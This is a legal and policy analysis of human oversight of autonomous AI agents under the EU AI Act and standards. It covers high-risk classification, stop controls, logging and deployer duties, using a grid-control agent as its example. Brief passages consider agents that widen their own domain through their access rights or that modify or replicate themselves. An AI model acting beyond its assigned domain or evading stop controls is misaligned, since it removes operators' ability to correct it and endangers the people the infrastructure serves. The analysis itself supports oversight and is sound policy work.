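# Human oversight of autonomous AI in safety-critical settings: what laws and standards require and what they leave open

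## The kinds of rules, whom they bind and the terms they use

Human oversight of artificial intelligence consists of the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Technical standards set related requirements for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Both kinds of rule have to work for AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions through software tools with little human involvement between steps.

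Suppose an electricity network operator uses an AI agent to control its equipment. The agent reads measurements from the substations, works out a better configuration and applies it by changing the settings of a protective relay and opening and closing switches. It checks the result and continues. This case is invented but plausible, since *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the management of critical infrastructure among the functions for which companies already deploy agents. If the agent begins a sequence that would cut off power to a whole district, who must be able to stop it, and under which rule?

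The company that builds an agent decides whether the engineer in the control room has a stop button and what the button does. The duty to provide one could come from a statute, a standard named in the purchase contract or a regulator's advice. If none of these applies, the company may have no such duty.

### Four kinds of instrument

Of the four kinds of rules, only binding law compels anyone by its own force. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national legislation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. Like most EU product law, the Act is deliberately general. According to the European Ombudsman, EU legislators have since 1985 confined such laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. A law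 written this way can require that people be able to interrupt a system but leave unstated how many seconds the interruption may take.

Harmonised standards supply that detail. The European Commission requests them from the European standards bodies, and a joint committee of two of these, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the set for the AI Act. Human oversight is one of the ten subjects on the Commission's list. A finished standard gains special legal effect only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it. Authorities must then presume that a system complying with the standard meets the legal requirement (the "presumption of conformity"), and the Commission explains that the burden of disproving this falls on them. A provider may meet the requirement another way, but it must then make the full case for compliance itself.

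Article 40 of the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". If an oversight standard does not address agents that hand work to other agents, a provider who follows it fully gains no presumption on that point. How much the standards will cover is in dispute. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies have publicly recognised agents as a distinct compliance problem. They also quote the Future Society, a policy institute, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

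According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, in October 2025 the two bodies gave a small group of experts the job of finishing the six most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If a draft passes its public enquiry, the bodies will skip the formal vote and take up any comments in the next version. If someone objects at the enquiry that a draft neglects agents, the bodies could therefore leave the problem until the second edition. According to Nannini and colleagues, only the draft on quality management had been through its enquiry in early 2026; the draft that covers human oversight had not yet reached that stage. As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" under certain conditions. Where there are neither standards nor common specifications,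 a provider has only the text of the Act to work from.

Voluntary standards form the third group. The most important for vocabulary is ISO/IEC 22989, in which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) and its sister body IEC define the main terms of AI. An organisation may follow such a standard because a customer or an insurer insists on it, but the British edition, BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". CEN adopted ISO/IEC 22989 unchanged as a European Standard (EN) in June 2023, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), but that does not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act. It defines terms and sets no requirements, and the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* points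 out that documents containing only guidance cannot support the presumption of conformity. The Centre, which is the Commission's science service, also notes that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom the system could harm.

Regulators' guidance, the last kind, creates no new duties but shows how an authority reads the law and probably how it will enforce it. The Commission's codes of practice are similar, in that they are voluntary and don't carry the presumption of conformity. Standards bodies also issue purely explanatory documents. One draft technical report, described in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, explains how the AI Act standards fit together and contains neither guidance nor requirements. There was little guidance on agents. Nannini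 and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published nothing specific to agents and its help desk called its own thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The Act assigns duties by role. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, which defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the network case, the vendor of the agent is the provider and the network operator is the deployer. The engineer on the night shift holds neither role, since she acts on the operator's behalf. If the operator's own staff had built the agent, the operator would hold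 both roles, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

A third company is usually involved besides these two, because most agents run on a large language model that somebody else trained. Nannini and colleagues stress that the law treats the model and the agent built on it separately, with one set of duties for the model's maker and another for the agent's provider. The company that has to design the stop button may therefore not be the one that knows most about how the model behaves.

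Almost everything the provider must do refers back to the system's intended purpose. This is the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider carries out the assessment alone or brings in an outside body, and in both cases the assessor needs an intended purpose to assess the system against.

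This works well for a device that does one thing. It is harder to apply to an agent that takes instructions in plain language, since the operator may ask it to balance voltages today and plan maintenance outages tomorrow. Nannini and colleagues advise drawing up an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than focusing on its architecture. For the network agent, that seems the right place to start. But the inventory can't be exhaustive if the agent may write and run its own code, because its possible actions can't all be listed. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft cybersecurity standard identifies open-ended code execution as a risk.

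### What "autonomous" means

The AI Act covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" but does not define "autonomy". ISO/IEC 22989 uses nearly the same phrase in a note to its definition of an AI system, but refers to levels of *automation* instead. ISO distinguishes the two terms. A system is automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions, but it is autonomous only if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight is "heteronomous", no matter how little help it needs. Clause 5.13 of the standard places these concepts on a single scale.

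| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| 1 | Assistance | The system assists an operator |
| 2 | Partial automation | The system runs some sub-functions by itself; control stays outside it |
| 3 | Conditional automation | The system sustains a specific task; an external agent stands ready to take over |
| 4 | High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without external intervention |
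| 5 | Full automation | The system performs its entire mission without external intervention |
| 6 | Autonomy | The system can change its domain of use or its goals without external intervention, control or oversight |

On this scale the network agent is at level 5 at most, even if it runs overnight with nobody watching, because the operator chose its goal and the equipment it may act on. Read strictly, "human oversight of autonomous AI" is close to a contradiction, and most people who use the phrase have levels 3 to 5 in mind. The definitions require only that control be external, not that it be human, so an agent supervised by another AI system would still count as heteronomous.

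Nannini and colleagues think no system belongs on the top level, level 5, which they call "full autonomy". In a footnote clarifying their terms, they assign a system that changes its own goals or domain without oversight to "the domain of science fiction", but they do not argue for this. Whether they are right depends largely on what counts as a goal. If it means the end that the operator assigned, the dismissal is at least plausible for the agents in their survey, which process refunds and screen job applications. If it includes the sub-goals along the way, agents already set these for themselves, and Nannini and colleagues list this ability among an agent's defining features. "Domain of use" is even less clear. A network agent with the task of reducing losses might find that the best remedy lies in a neighbouring substation that nobody mentioned. If its access rights allow it to act there,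 it has widened its domain in an ordinary sense. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, take the possibility more seriously. They reserve the highest level of their own scale for systems that modify or replicate themselves, and they list the risks of such systems. That seems safer for people who write rules, because a committee that regards the top level as fiction has little reason to write requirements for it. The same concern applies to recursive systems, whose outputs change, direct, check or build AI systems.

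Adaptiveness, meaning change in a system's behaviour after deployment, is often called autonomy but is a separate property. ISO's nearest term, continuous learning, covers only incremental training during operation. Nannini and colleagues read "adaptiveness" in the Act more broadly, to include an agent's accumulated memory and its adjustments to feedback. An agent can be fully automated without changing after deployment, and an agent that does adapt can be limited to giving advice.

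Capability is what a system can do if people let it. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that some writers define autonomy as the absence of human oversight and others as the ability to act in, and adapt to, a complex environment. Their own scale follows the second definition and is based on whether a supervisor can see how the system reaches its outputs, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether the system learns in operation, whether it can adjust its interactions with the help of others, and whether it can modify or copy itself. These criteria describe the machine, not whether anyone is watching it. Some scales do link capability and autonomy. In the one by Morris and colleagues, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises it, higher levels of autonomy become achievable as capabilities progress. But greater capability doesn't require greater autonomy. The network operator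 can keep a very capable agent in an advisory role, or leave a crude script in sole charge of a switch.

Individual industries have their own vocabularies. For uncrewed aircraft, ISO's draft *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)* runs from "no autonomy" at level 0 to "full autonomy" at level 5, based on how human and machine divide the work. A glossary for the future-flight sector from BSI (2024), the British standards body, treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control, which is nearly the reverse of the definition in ISO/IEC 22989.

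### Where the person stands

A level of automation describes the machine's share of the work but does not specify what the person does. The person could have any of at least three quite different jobs.

In one arrangement, a person approves each action. The network agent proposes to open a switch and waits until the engineer confirms. In another, the agent opens the switch without waiting for approval, while the engineer monitors its actions on a screen and can halt it. In the last, the engineer sets limits beforehand and does not have to supervise the agent as it works. She decides which devices it may touch, within what range of settings, and which lines it must never disconnect. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, describes a similar range. At one end, the application cannot complete any task without human operation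 or confirmation. At the other, people decide only whether to use it and perhaps give it a destination, as with a self-driving car. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) reports a classification by Cihon and colleagues that includes another arrangement, in which the agent consults a person only when it has finished. That suits a data analysis, which somebody can redo, but is of little use when the agent has already cut off a district's power.

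The common phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between these jobs. Gipiškis and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" both for all supervision by people and for one of its three varieties, in which a person influences most or all of the system's decisions. The other two are "human-on-the-loop", for a supervisor who does not usually need to intervene, and "human-out-of-the-loop", for someone who never or rarely supervises. A vendor who promises a human in the loop may therefore mean that a person approves every switching operation, or only that a technician monitors a dashboard.

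A second weakness of the loop vocabulary is that it only describes whether someone is present while the system runs. Someone who set the agent's limits and went home counts as out of the loop, just like someone who switched the agent on and gave it no thought. Yet those limits, if the software enforces them, may constrain the agent more than a tired colleague at a screen would. Of the three jobs, approving requires enough time and information for each decision, monitoring requires sustained attention and a working control, and setting limits requires foreseeing the situations that matter. A rule that requires "human oversight" without specifying the job does not determine what the provider must build. The Joint Research Centre doubts that standards could prescribe oversight measures for every system, and wants them instead to specify how providers choose, implement and test such measures.

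For the network operator, "who must be able to stop it?" divides into several questions. What do the laws and standards that apply to the agent require, and of whom? What do they leave unspecified once a system acts alone for long periods, modifies itself, or directs, checks and builds other AI systems? The operator may also surround the agent with a governance architecture, a designed arrangement of limits, monitors, human decision points, stopping functions, change controls and records. Where does that architecture fit among the rules, and what can it add to them?

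## Which systems count as high-risk, and which law applies to them

Whether the engineer in the control room has a legal right to a stop control depends first on how the law classifies the network agent. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. The Act's test for a high-risk system differs from an engineer's test for a safety-critical one, so some systems meet both tests and others only one.

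Software that decides university admissions is high-risk under the Act because it can change the course of a person's education and working life, even though it cannot physically hurt anyone. Yet some AI used in safety-critical installations falls outside the Act's critical-infrastructure category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because the category takes its scope from a directive that leaves nuclear matters to other law. Oil pipelines and hydrogen storage are also outside the category. These installations have their own safety rules, but Article 14 does not apply to them through this category.

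### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6(1) applies to products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, which already fall under the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I to the Act. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is one of these products, or a "safety component" of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. If the law allows the maker to do the whole check alone, the product's AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it could hurt someone.

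Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards for every relevant requirement. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission states that taking this option does not change whether a product is classed as high-risk. Some companies had hoped it would, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Under the amended Article 43, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the manufacturer keeps the option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's high-risk requirements, so the option is of little use until these exist.

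Under the other route, Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, regardless of product law. The annex lists uses in eight areas, including employment, credit, policing and border control. For critical infrastructure, another of the eight, it covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The network agent could qualify as high-risk only under this entry.

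Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system on the list if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions or does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider decides this itself, but it must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database.

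### What makes something a safety component

The term "safety component" appears in both routes, so its definition helps determine which systems count as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition in July 2026 because legislators found the original wording too unclear for providers to apply. Under the current Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The amendment specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks.

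An AI system can therefore meet either of two tests, one based on its purpose and the other on the consequences of its failure. The provider largely controls the first, since it writes the instructions and sales material that state the purpose, but has less control over the second. In its draft, the European Commission counts wrong outputs, outages, gradual drift and late responses as failures, but requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger.

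The same amendment added three paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1c) narrows the condition about outside assessment by excluding assessments that a product needs solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. Under Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control are not safety components. Under Article 6(1b), a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. These two provisions seem to change little, because most of the systems that Article 6(1a) excludes would have failed both tests anyway. They do matter for the vendor of an agent, who could easily describe the product as "automation", because Article 6(1b) makes the agent a safety component despite that description if its failure would endanger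 health and safety.

The text can be read either way on whether a system that endangers only property is high-risk. Article 3(14) covers property as well as people, whereas Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose an optimiser could burn down an empty building but could not hurt anyone. Its provider might argue that Article 6(1a) excludes it and that Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion. An authority could reply that a system which can start a fire is not used "solely" for non-safety aspects.

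### Adding a person does not change the class

According to the European Commission's draft, a system for a use in Annex III can be high-risk even if a person checks everything it does. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human review does not change. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, so that oversight cannot also be the reason a system is not high-risk.

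In one narrow qualification, the draft says that the person's role may help to show that a system does only procedural or preparatory work and is therefore exempt under Article 6(3). Merely requiring human involvement is not enough. A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by dividing one high-risk task among several linked agents.

The draft's examples from electricity grids fit this principle poorly. A system that warns a control centre of coming outages is not high-risk, partly because it does not act by itself and only gives the operator more options. A system that finds anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check is not high-risk either, but one that finds them to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown is high-risk. A vendor could describe the same software in any of these ways.

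These examples may still change, because the guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

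American law on medical software gives the human reviewer a very different role. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took certain software for clinical decision support out of the definition of a medical device, and so out of device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption has four conditions:

- The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
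- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, as opposed to a patient, in decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that recommends a drug and shows the patient data and guideline behind its advice may therefore need no clearance as a device, but it remains a device if it doesn't show this information. The FDA explains in guidance how it applies the conditions, and it can revise that guidance without an act of Congress.

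Under the American rule, a clinician's ability to check the software can replace regulation of the device, whereas the AI Act makes a person's ability to check the system one of its requirements. The American approach is reasonable only to the extent that clinicians with access to the reasons for the software's output actually examine them. The comparison is not exact, because medical software normally enters the AI Act's high-risk class through Article 6(1), while the Commission's remarks on human involvement relate to Annex III.

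### Section A and Section B of Annex I

Whether Article 14 applies to a regulated product depends on which section of Annex I lists the legislation covering that product, not on high-risk status alone.

Section A lists the laws on medical devices, lifts, toys, gas appliances and several other products. The Act's requirements apply directly to these products, and the provider shows compliance in the conformity assessment that the product law already requires. Under Article 2(13), added by the 2026 amendment, the Commission is to specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already offers equal or better protection, so that the corresponding duties in the Act can be limited. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way.

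Section B covers cars, aircraft, trains, ships and, since July 2026, machinery. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to these products: Article 6(1), a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and a group of final provisions that mostly amend other laws. A robot's AI can therefore be "high-risk" without Article 14, the oversight requirement, binding the company that makes it. The company has to meet that requirement only once the rules for its sector incorporate it.

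The law requires this more firmly in some sectors than in others. When the Commission adopts civil aviation rules on AI safety components, the Act's requirements "shall be taken into account", but the Commission has no deadline for adopting such rules. The law is stricter for machinery, where the Commission must use delegated acts (a type of secondary legislation) to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The delegated acts must ensure that the Act's requirements "are reflected", keep the level of protection consistent with the Act, and apply by 2 August 2028.

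The delegated acts must also reflect the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. That list omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. A manufacturer may therefore have to design a robot for human oversight even though the warehouse that uses it has no duty under the AI Act to assign someone to oversee it. General workplace safety law may fill this gap, but it does not mention AI.

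The high-risk requirements apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027). A table in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) gives the 2026 date for both groups, but the European Commission confirms the 2027 date for Annex I.

### Four cases

The table shows how these rules apply to four systems. The first three entries hold only if the product needs a third-party assessment, because Article 6(1) does not apply otherwise.

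| System | Is it a safety component? | Source of the oversight requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency optimiser in a gas appliance | Yes, if its failure could cause poisoning, fire or explosion | AI Act directly (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| Lift-door timer | Yes, because a malfunction could injure someone | AI Act directly (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| Warehouse robot's detector of people | Yes, because its purpose is to prevent injury | Machinery Regulation, once amended | By 2 August 2028 |
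| Grid agent | Probably, if the state has designated the operator as critical | AI Act directly (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |

The gas optimiser, an example from the Commission's draft, is meant to reduce gas use, which is not a safety function. It still meets the second test if the appliance's design allows a fault in the AI to produce carbon monoxide. But if an independent valve cuts off the gas at the first sign of danger, whatever the optimiser does, its provider can reasonably argue that a failure endangers nobody. A program that only learns when a household wants its heating on meets neither test, since the worst result is a cold room or a high bill.

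A lift door timer can injure a passenger by closing the doors on her, so describing it as a way to move people faster doesn't help the provider avoid the high-risk classification, even if the description is sincere.

Robots are the clearest case under the definition, but the rest of the law is hardest to apply to them. The European Commission's example of a safety function is a vision system that detects a person in a robot's working area and stops or slows the machine. However, machinery law requires an outside assessment only for listed categories, some of which it defines by self-evolving behaviour. A warehouse robot outside those categories is not high-risk, regardless of its weight. The maker of a robot within them has to consult the Machinery Regulation, which does not yet contain the new AI requirements.

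The grid agent is harder to classify. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, it can be high-risk only if a member state has identified its intended user as critical under the EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities. The draft also counts a system as a safety component of infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes systems that merely optimise performance. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) calls this a "narrow gateway". A vendor who markets the agent as a way to reduce energy losses might conclude that it is not high-risk.

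The draft itself gives reason to doubt that conclusion. Its safety functions include controlling another system that performs a safety function. The agent arguably does this when it changes the settings of a protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault. The draft also treats a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic flow. An agent that opens and closes switches seems much closer to the system that adjusts traffic lights.

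The other reason is that the draft's treatment of infrastructure appears to conflict with the Act. The draft in effect drops the consequence test for infrastructure and keeps only the purpose test. But Article 6(1b), which Parliament and Council adopted some weeks after the draft appeared, applies to the whole Act and makes no exception for infrastructure. If a wrong switching operation would endanger people, the agent is a safety component under that paragraph, whatever the vendor calls it. Guidelines cannot override the Act, so this reading is probably the better one, although the Commission may defend its own in the final version.

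A general-purpose agent can fall into the high-risk class because of how its vendor markets it. According to the European Commission, if the sales material presents a system as suitable for almost anything, its intended purpose includes high-risk uses, and a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't help if the marketing promotes those uses. If the vendor has clearly limited the product to office work but the network operator connects it to switchgear, the operator becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The vendor must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system. If it has, the operator would have to demonstrate compliance without being entitled to that help, for an agent whose workings it may hardly know.

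The Commission also wants assessors to consider whether a redundant or backup system could prevent the harm. If the network has protection that the agent cannot alter, the case for calling the agent a safety component is weaker. This is a sensible way to measure risk, but an operator who installs good independent protection may lose the legal claim to an agent that its engineers can oversee and stop.

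### Less duplication, or less protection

Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that disagreement over Annex I delayed agreement on the 2026 changes beyond late April, when it had been due. In the recitals to the amending regulation, Parliament and Council say they transferred machinery because two sets of rules overlapped for the same machines. They justify the later dates by saying that the lack of standards and national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. In *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), ERTICO, a transport-sector organisation, welcomes the lighter administrative burden and greater consistency between sectors.

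The delay postpones the Act's protection by sixteen months for systems under Annex III and by twelve months for those under Annex I. Until the requirements apply, the Act does not oblige anyone to give the network engineer a stop control. Many systems will go without the protection for even longer, because the Act exempts those already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one lift with a given door timer in July 2028, it can go on selling that model for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

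The transfer of machinery to Section B did not itself cause the delay, since the Act's requirements would have applied from the same day, 2 August 2028, had machinery stayed in Section A. The transfer matters if the Commission is late, because Article 14 would have taken effect automatically in Section A, whereas in Section B the oversight requirement takes effect only through the delegated acts. Either Parliament or Council can block these by objecting within two months. The amending regulation sets a deadline but provides no fallback if the Commission misses it. Existing machinery law would still apply to the robot, but the requirements written specifically for AI would not.

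The argument from duplication is fairly strong for machinery, whose makers have long had to fit emergency stops and guard against moving parts. For the same reason, the argument from missing standards is less convincing, at least for the stop control, which manufacturers know how to build without a new AI standard. It is stronger for the parts of oversight specific to AI, such as enabling a person to recognise when the system's output is wrong.

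## What the law means by human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act has five paragraphs. The first four apply to every high-risk system, and the last adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. All five concern the design of the system, so they bind the provider. Article 26 contains the deployer's duties. The consolidated text from Osborne Clarke shows that the July 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

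### "Effectively overseen"

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons, meaning human beings, can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". A second AI system that supervises the network agent therefore cannot satisfy the requirement by itself, even though ISO's vocabulary would treat it as external control. If the agent runs all night, its provider must make oversight possible all night, but the paragraph does not require anyone to watch at every moment. Whether an engineer sits at the screen depends on the oversight measures the provider chooses and on how the operator staffs the control room.

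The Act does not define "effectively". The best clue is the purpose of oversight given in paragraph 2, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. By that measure, a display of accurate graphs is not effective oversight if nobody could use it to prevent an injury. These risks include those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. The agent's provider therefore has to consider what happens if another company's software gives it bad instructions.

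Paragraph 2 also says that oversight matters especially for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Under Article 9, on risk management, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and add controls for those it cannot eliminate. If a feasible design change would remove a dangerous fault in the agent, the provider may not leave the fault in place and count on the engineer to catch it.

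Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. A more autonomous system therefore needs more oversight, but the paragraph does not specify how much, and autonomy also makes a system harder to oversee. A non-binding guide to Article 14 from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, sensibly proposes that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the other checks and the governance around it must be.

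The Act lets the provider use either or both of two kinds of oversight measures. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, for example by blocking the agent's access to certain switches. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second engineer on shift during storms.

Article 14 does not require providers to build in constraints that the system cannot override, although the German engineering association VDE says in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that they must. Such a rule would be valuable for agents. The idea comes from recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which recommends these constraints only where appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

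### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do. The examples in the right-hand column apply the list to the network agent.

| Article 14(4) | What the person must be able to do | The engineer in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that nobody tested the agent with two substations offline |
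| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output ("automation bias") | She checks the fortieth switching plan although the first 39 were right |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | She knows whether "92%" is a line's load or the agent's confidence |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She closes a switch that the agent has opened |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | She stops a sequence before the district loses power |

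Point (b) is unusual for a product rule because it depends on the awareness of a customer's employees, which a manufacturer cannot build into the product. AESIA suggests a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether its users notice. The operator could then at least count how many errors users catch. In a control room, the planted errors must not reach the real switches. The next section looks at the evidence on whether people can sustain such vigilance over months.

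For point (c), the Spanish guide recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, use language suited to the reader, and include counterfactuals, which describe what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result. In one of the guide's examples, a system that awards social aid should be able to show a rejected family the conditions under which the family would have qualified. Similarly, the network agent could report that it would have left a line connected if the load had been a tenth lower.

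Point (e) is weaker than most summaries suggest. It requires that a person can intervene in the system's operation *or* interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Read literally, it would allow a provider to comply by letting the engineer change the agent's targets while it runs, with no stop control. AESIA reads the point as requiring a way to deactivate the system, through a mechanism, a procedure or both. That is the more natural reading for any system that acts on its own, and it is hard to see how a provider could justify leaving a stop control out of an agent that can cut off a district.

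A stop control also has to leave the system in a safe state, which the Act does not define. If the agent has disconnected one line but not yet connected its replacement, stopping it then could overload the rest of the network. The provider therefore has to work out beforehand where in each sequence the agent may safely halt.

### "As appropriate and proportionate"

The law requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which makes sense given how different the systems it covers are. Software that ranks job applications hardly needs an emergency stop, because nothing happens to the applicants until a recruiter acts on the ranking. The recruiter needs to be able to understand the ranking and disregard it.

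Article 14 leaves the provider of the network agent to decide how quickly the agent must respond to the stop command, whether the command must still work when the data link to the substation fails, how many agents one engineer may supervise, and how much of an agent's planning she must be able to see. For critical infrastructure, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself under Article 43, so nobody outside the company has to review these decisions before the product goes on sale.

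The provider's discretion has limits. The qualification appears only in paragraph 4, whereas the duty in paragraph 1 to make effective oversight possible has no exception. A provider may therefore omit an ability that would add nothing, but it may not omit so many that nobody can oversee the system effectively. It must also record its reasoning because, as VDE points out, the technical documentation has to include an assessment of the oversight measures, which an authority can later ask to see. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the measures too, so the operator can compare them with what its engineers need before buying the system.

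### Two people for a biometric match

Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is approval before action, one of the three jobs distinguished in section 1. No other part of Article 14 prescribes a particular job or a number of people.

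The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer helps less if they rely on the first one's judgment. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer simply trusts the first, the rate stays at one in ten and the second review only adds delay.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are among the most obvious users of these systems, so legislators could exempt a large share of the cases the rule seems to be written for.

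### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the network operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The operator must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions, and must monitor the system based on them. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

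Article 26's competence requirement is stricter than the Act's general duty on "AI literacy". Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* explains that, since the 2026 amendment, companies must support literacy among their staff but need not guarantee any particular level. Training records might satisfy that duty, but they would not show that the engineer on the night shift is competent to oversee the agent or has the authority to stop it without first calling a manager.

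Commentators disagree about whether deployers must carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that they need not. On its reading, the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and the monitoring duty requires only passive observation, and suspending use if a risk appears. AESIA's guide, however, states that the deployer must implement the measures, and VDE lists this among the deployer's tasks.

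The text mostly supports AESIA and VDE. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the deployer to ensure that it follows those instructions. If they call for a second engineer during storms, an operator who leaves one engineer alone in a storm is not following them. But Gardhouse and colleagues have a point when the instructions are vague. If they only describe a dashboard that staff can use to supervise the agent, the operator has little to implement. The strength of the deployer's duty therefore depends heavily on how the provider words the instructions.

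### Logs

Someone who was not watching when the agent acted needs a record of what it did. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications (unplanned changes that affect compliance or alter the assessed purpose), and support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

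The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified it. For other systems, the Act requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". It does not specify whether the network agent must record the plans it considered and rejected, or whether anyone must record that an engineer pressed the stop button.

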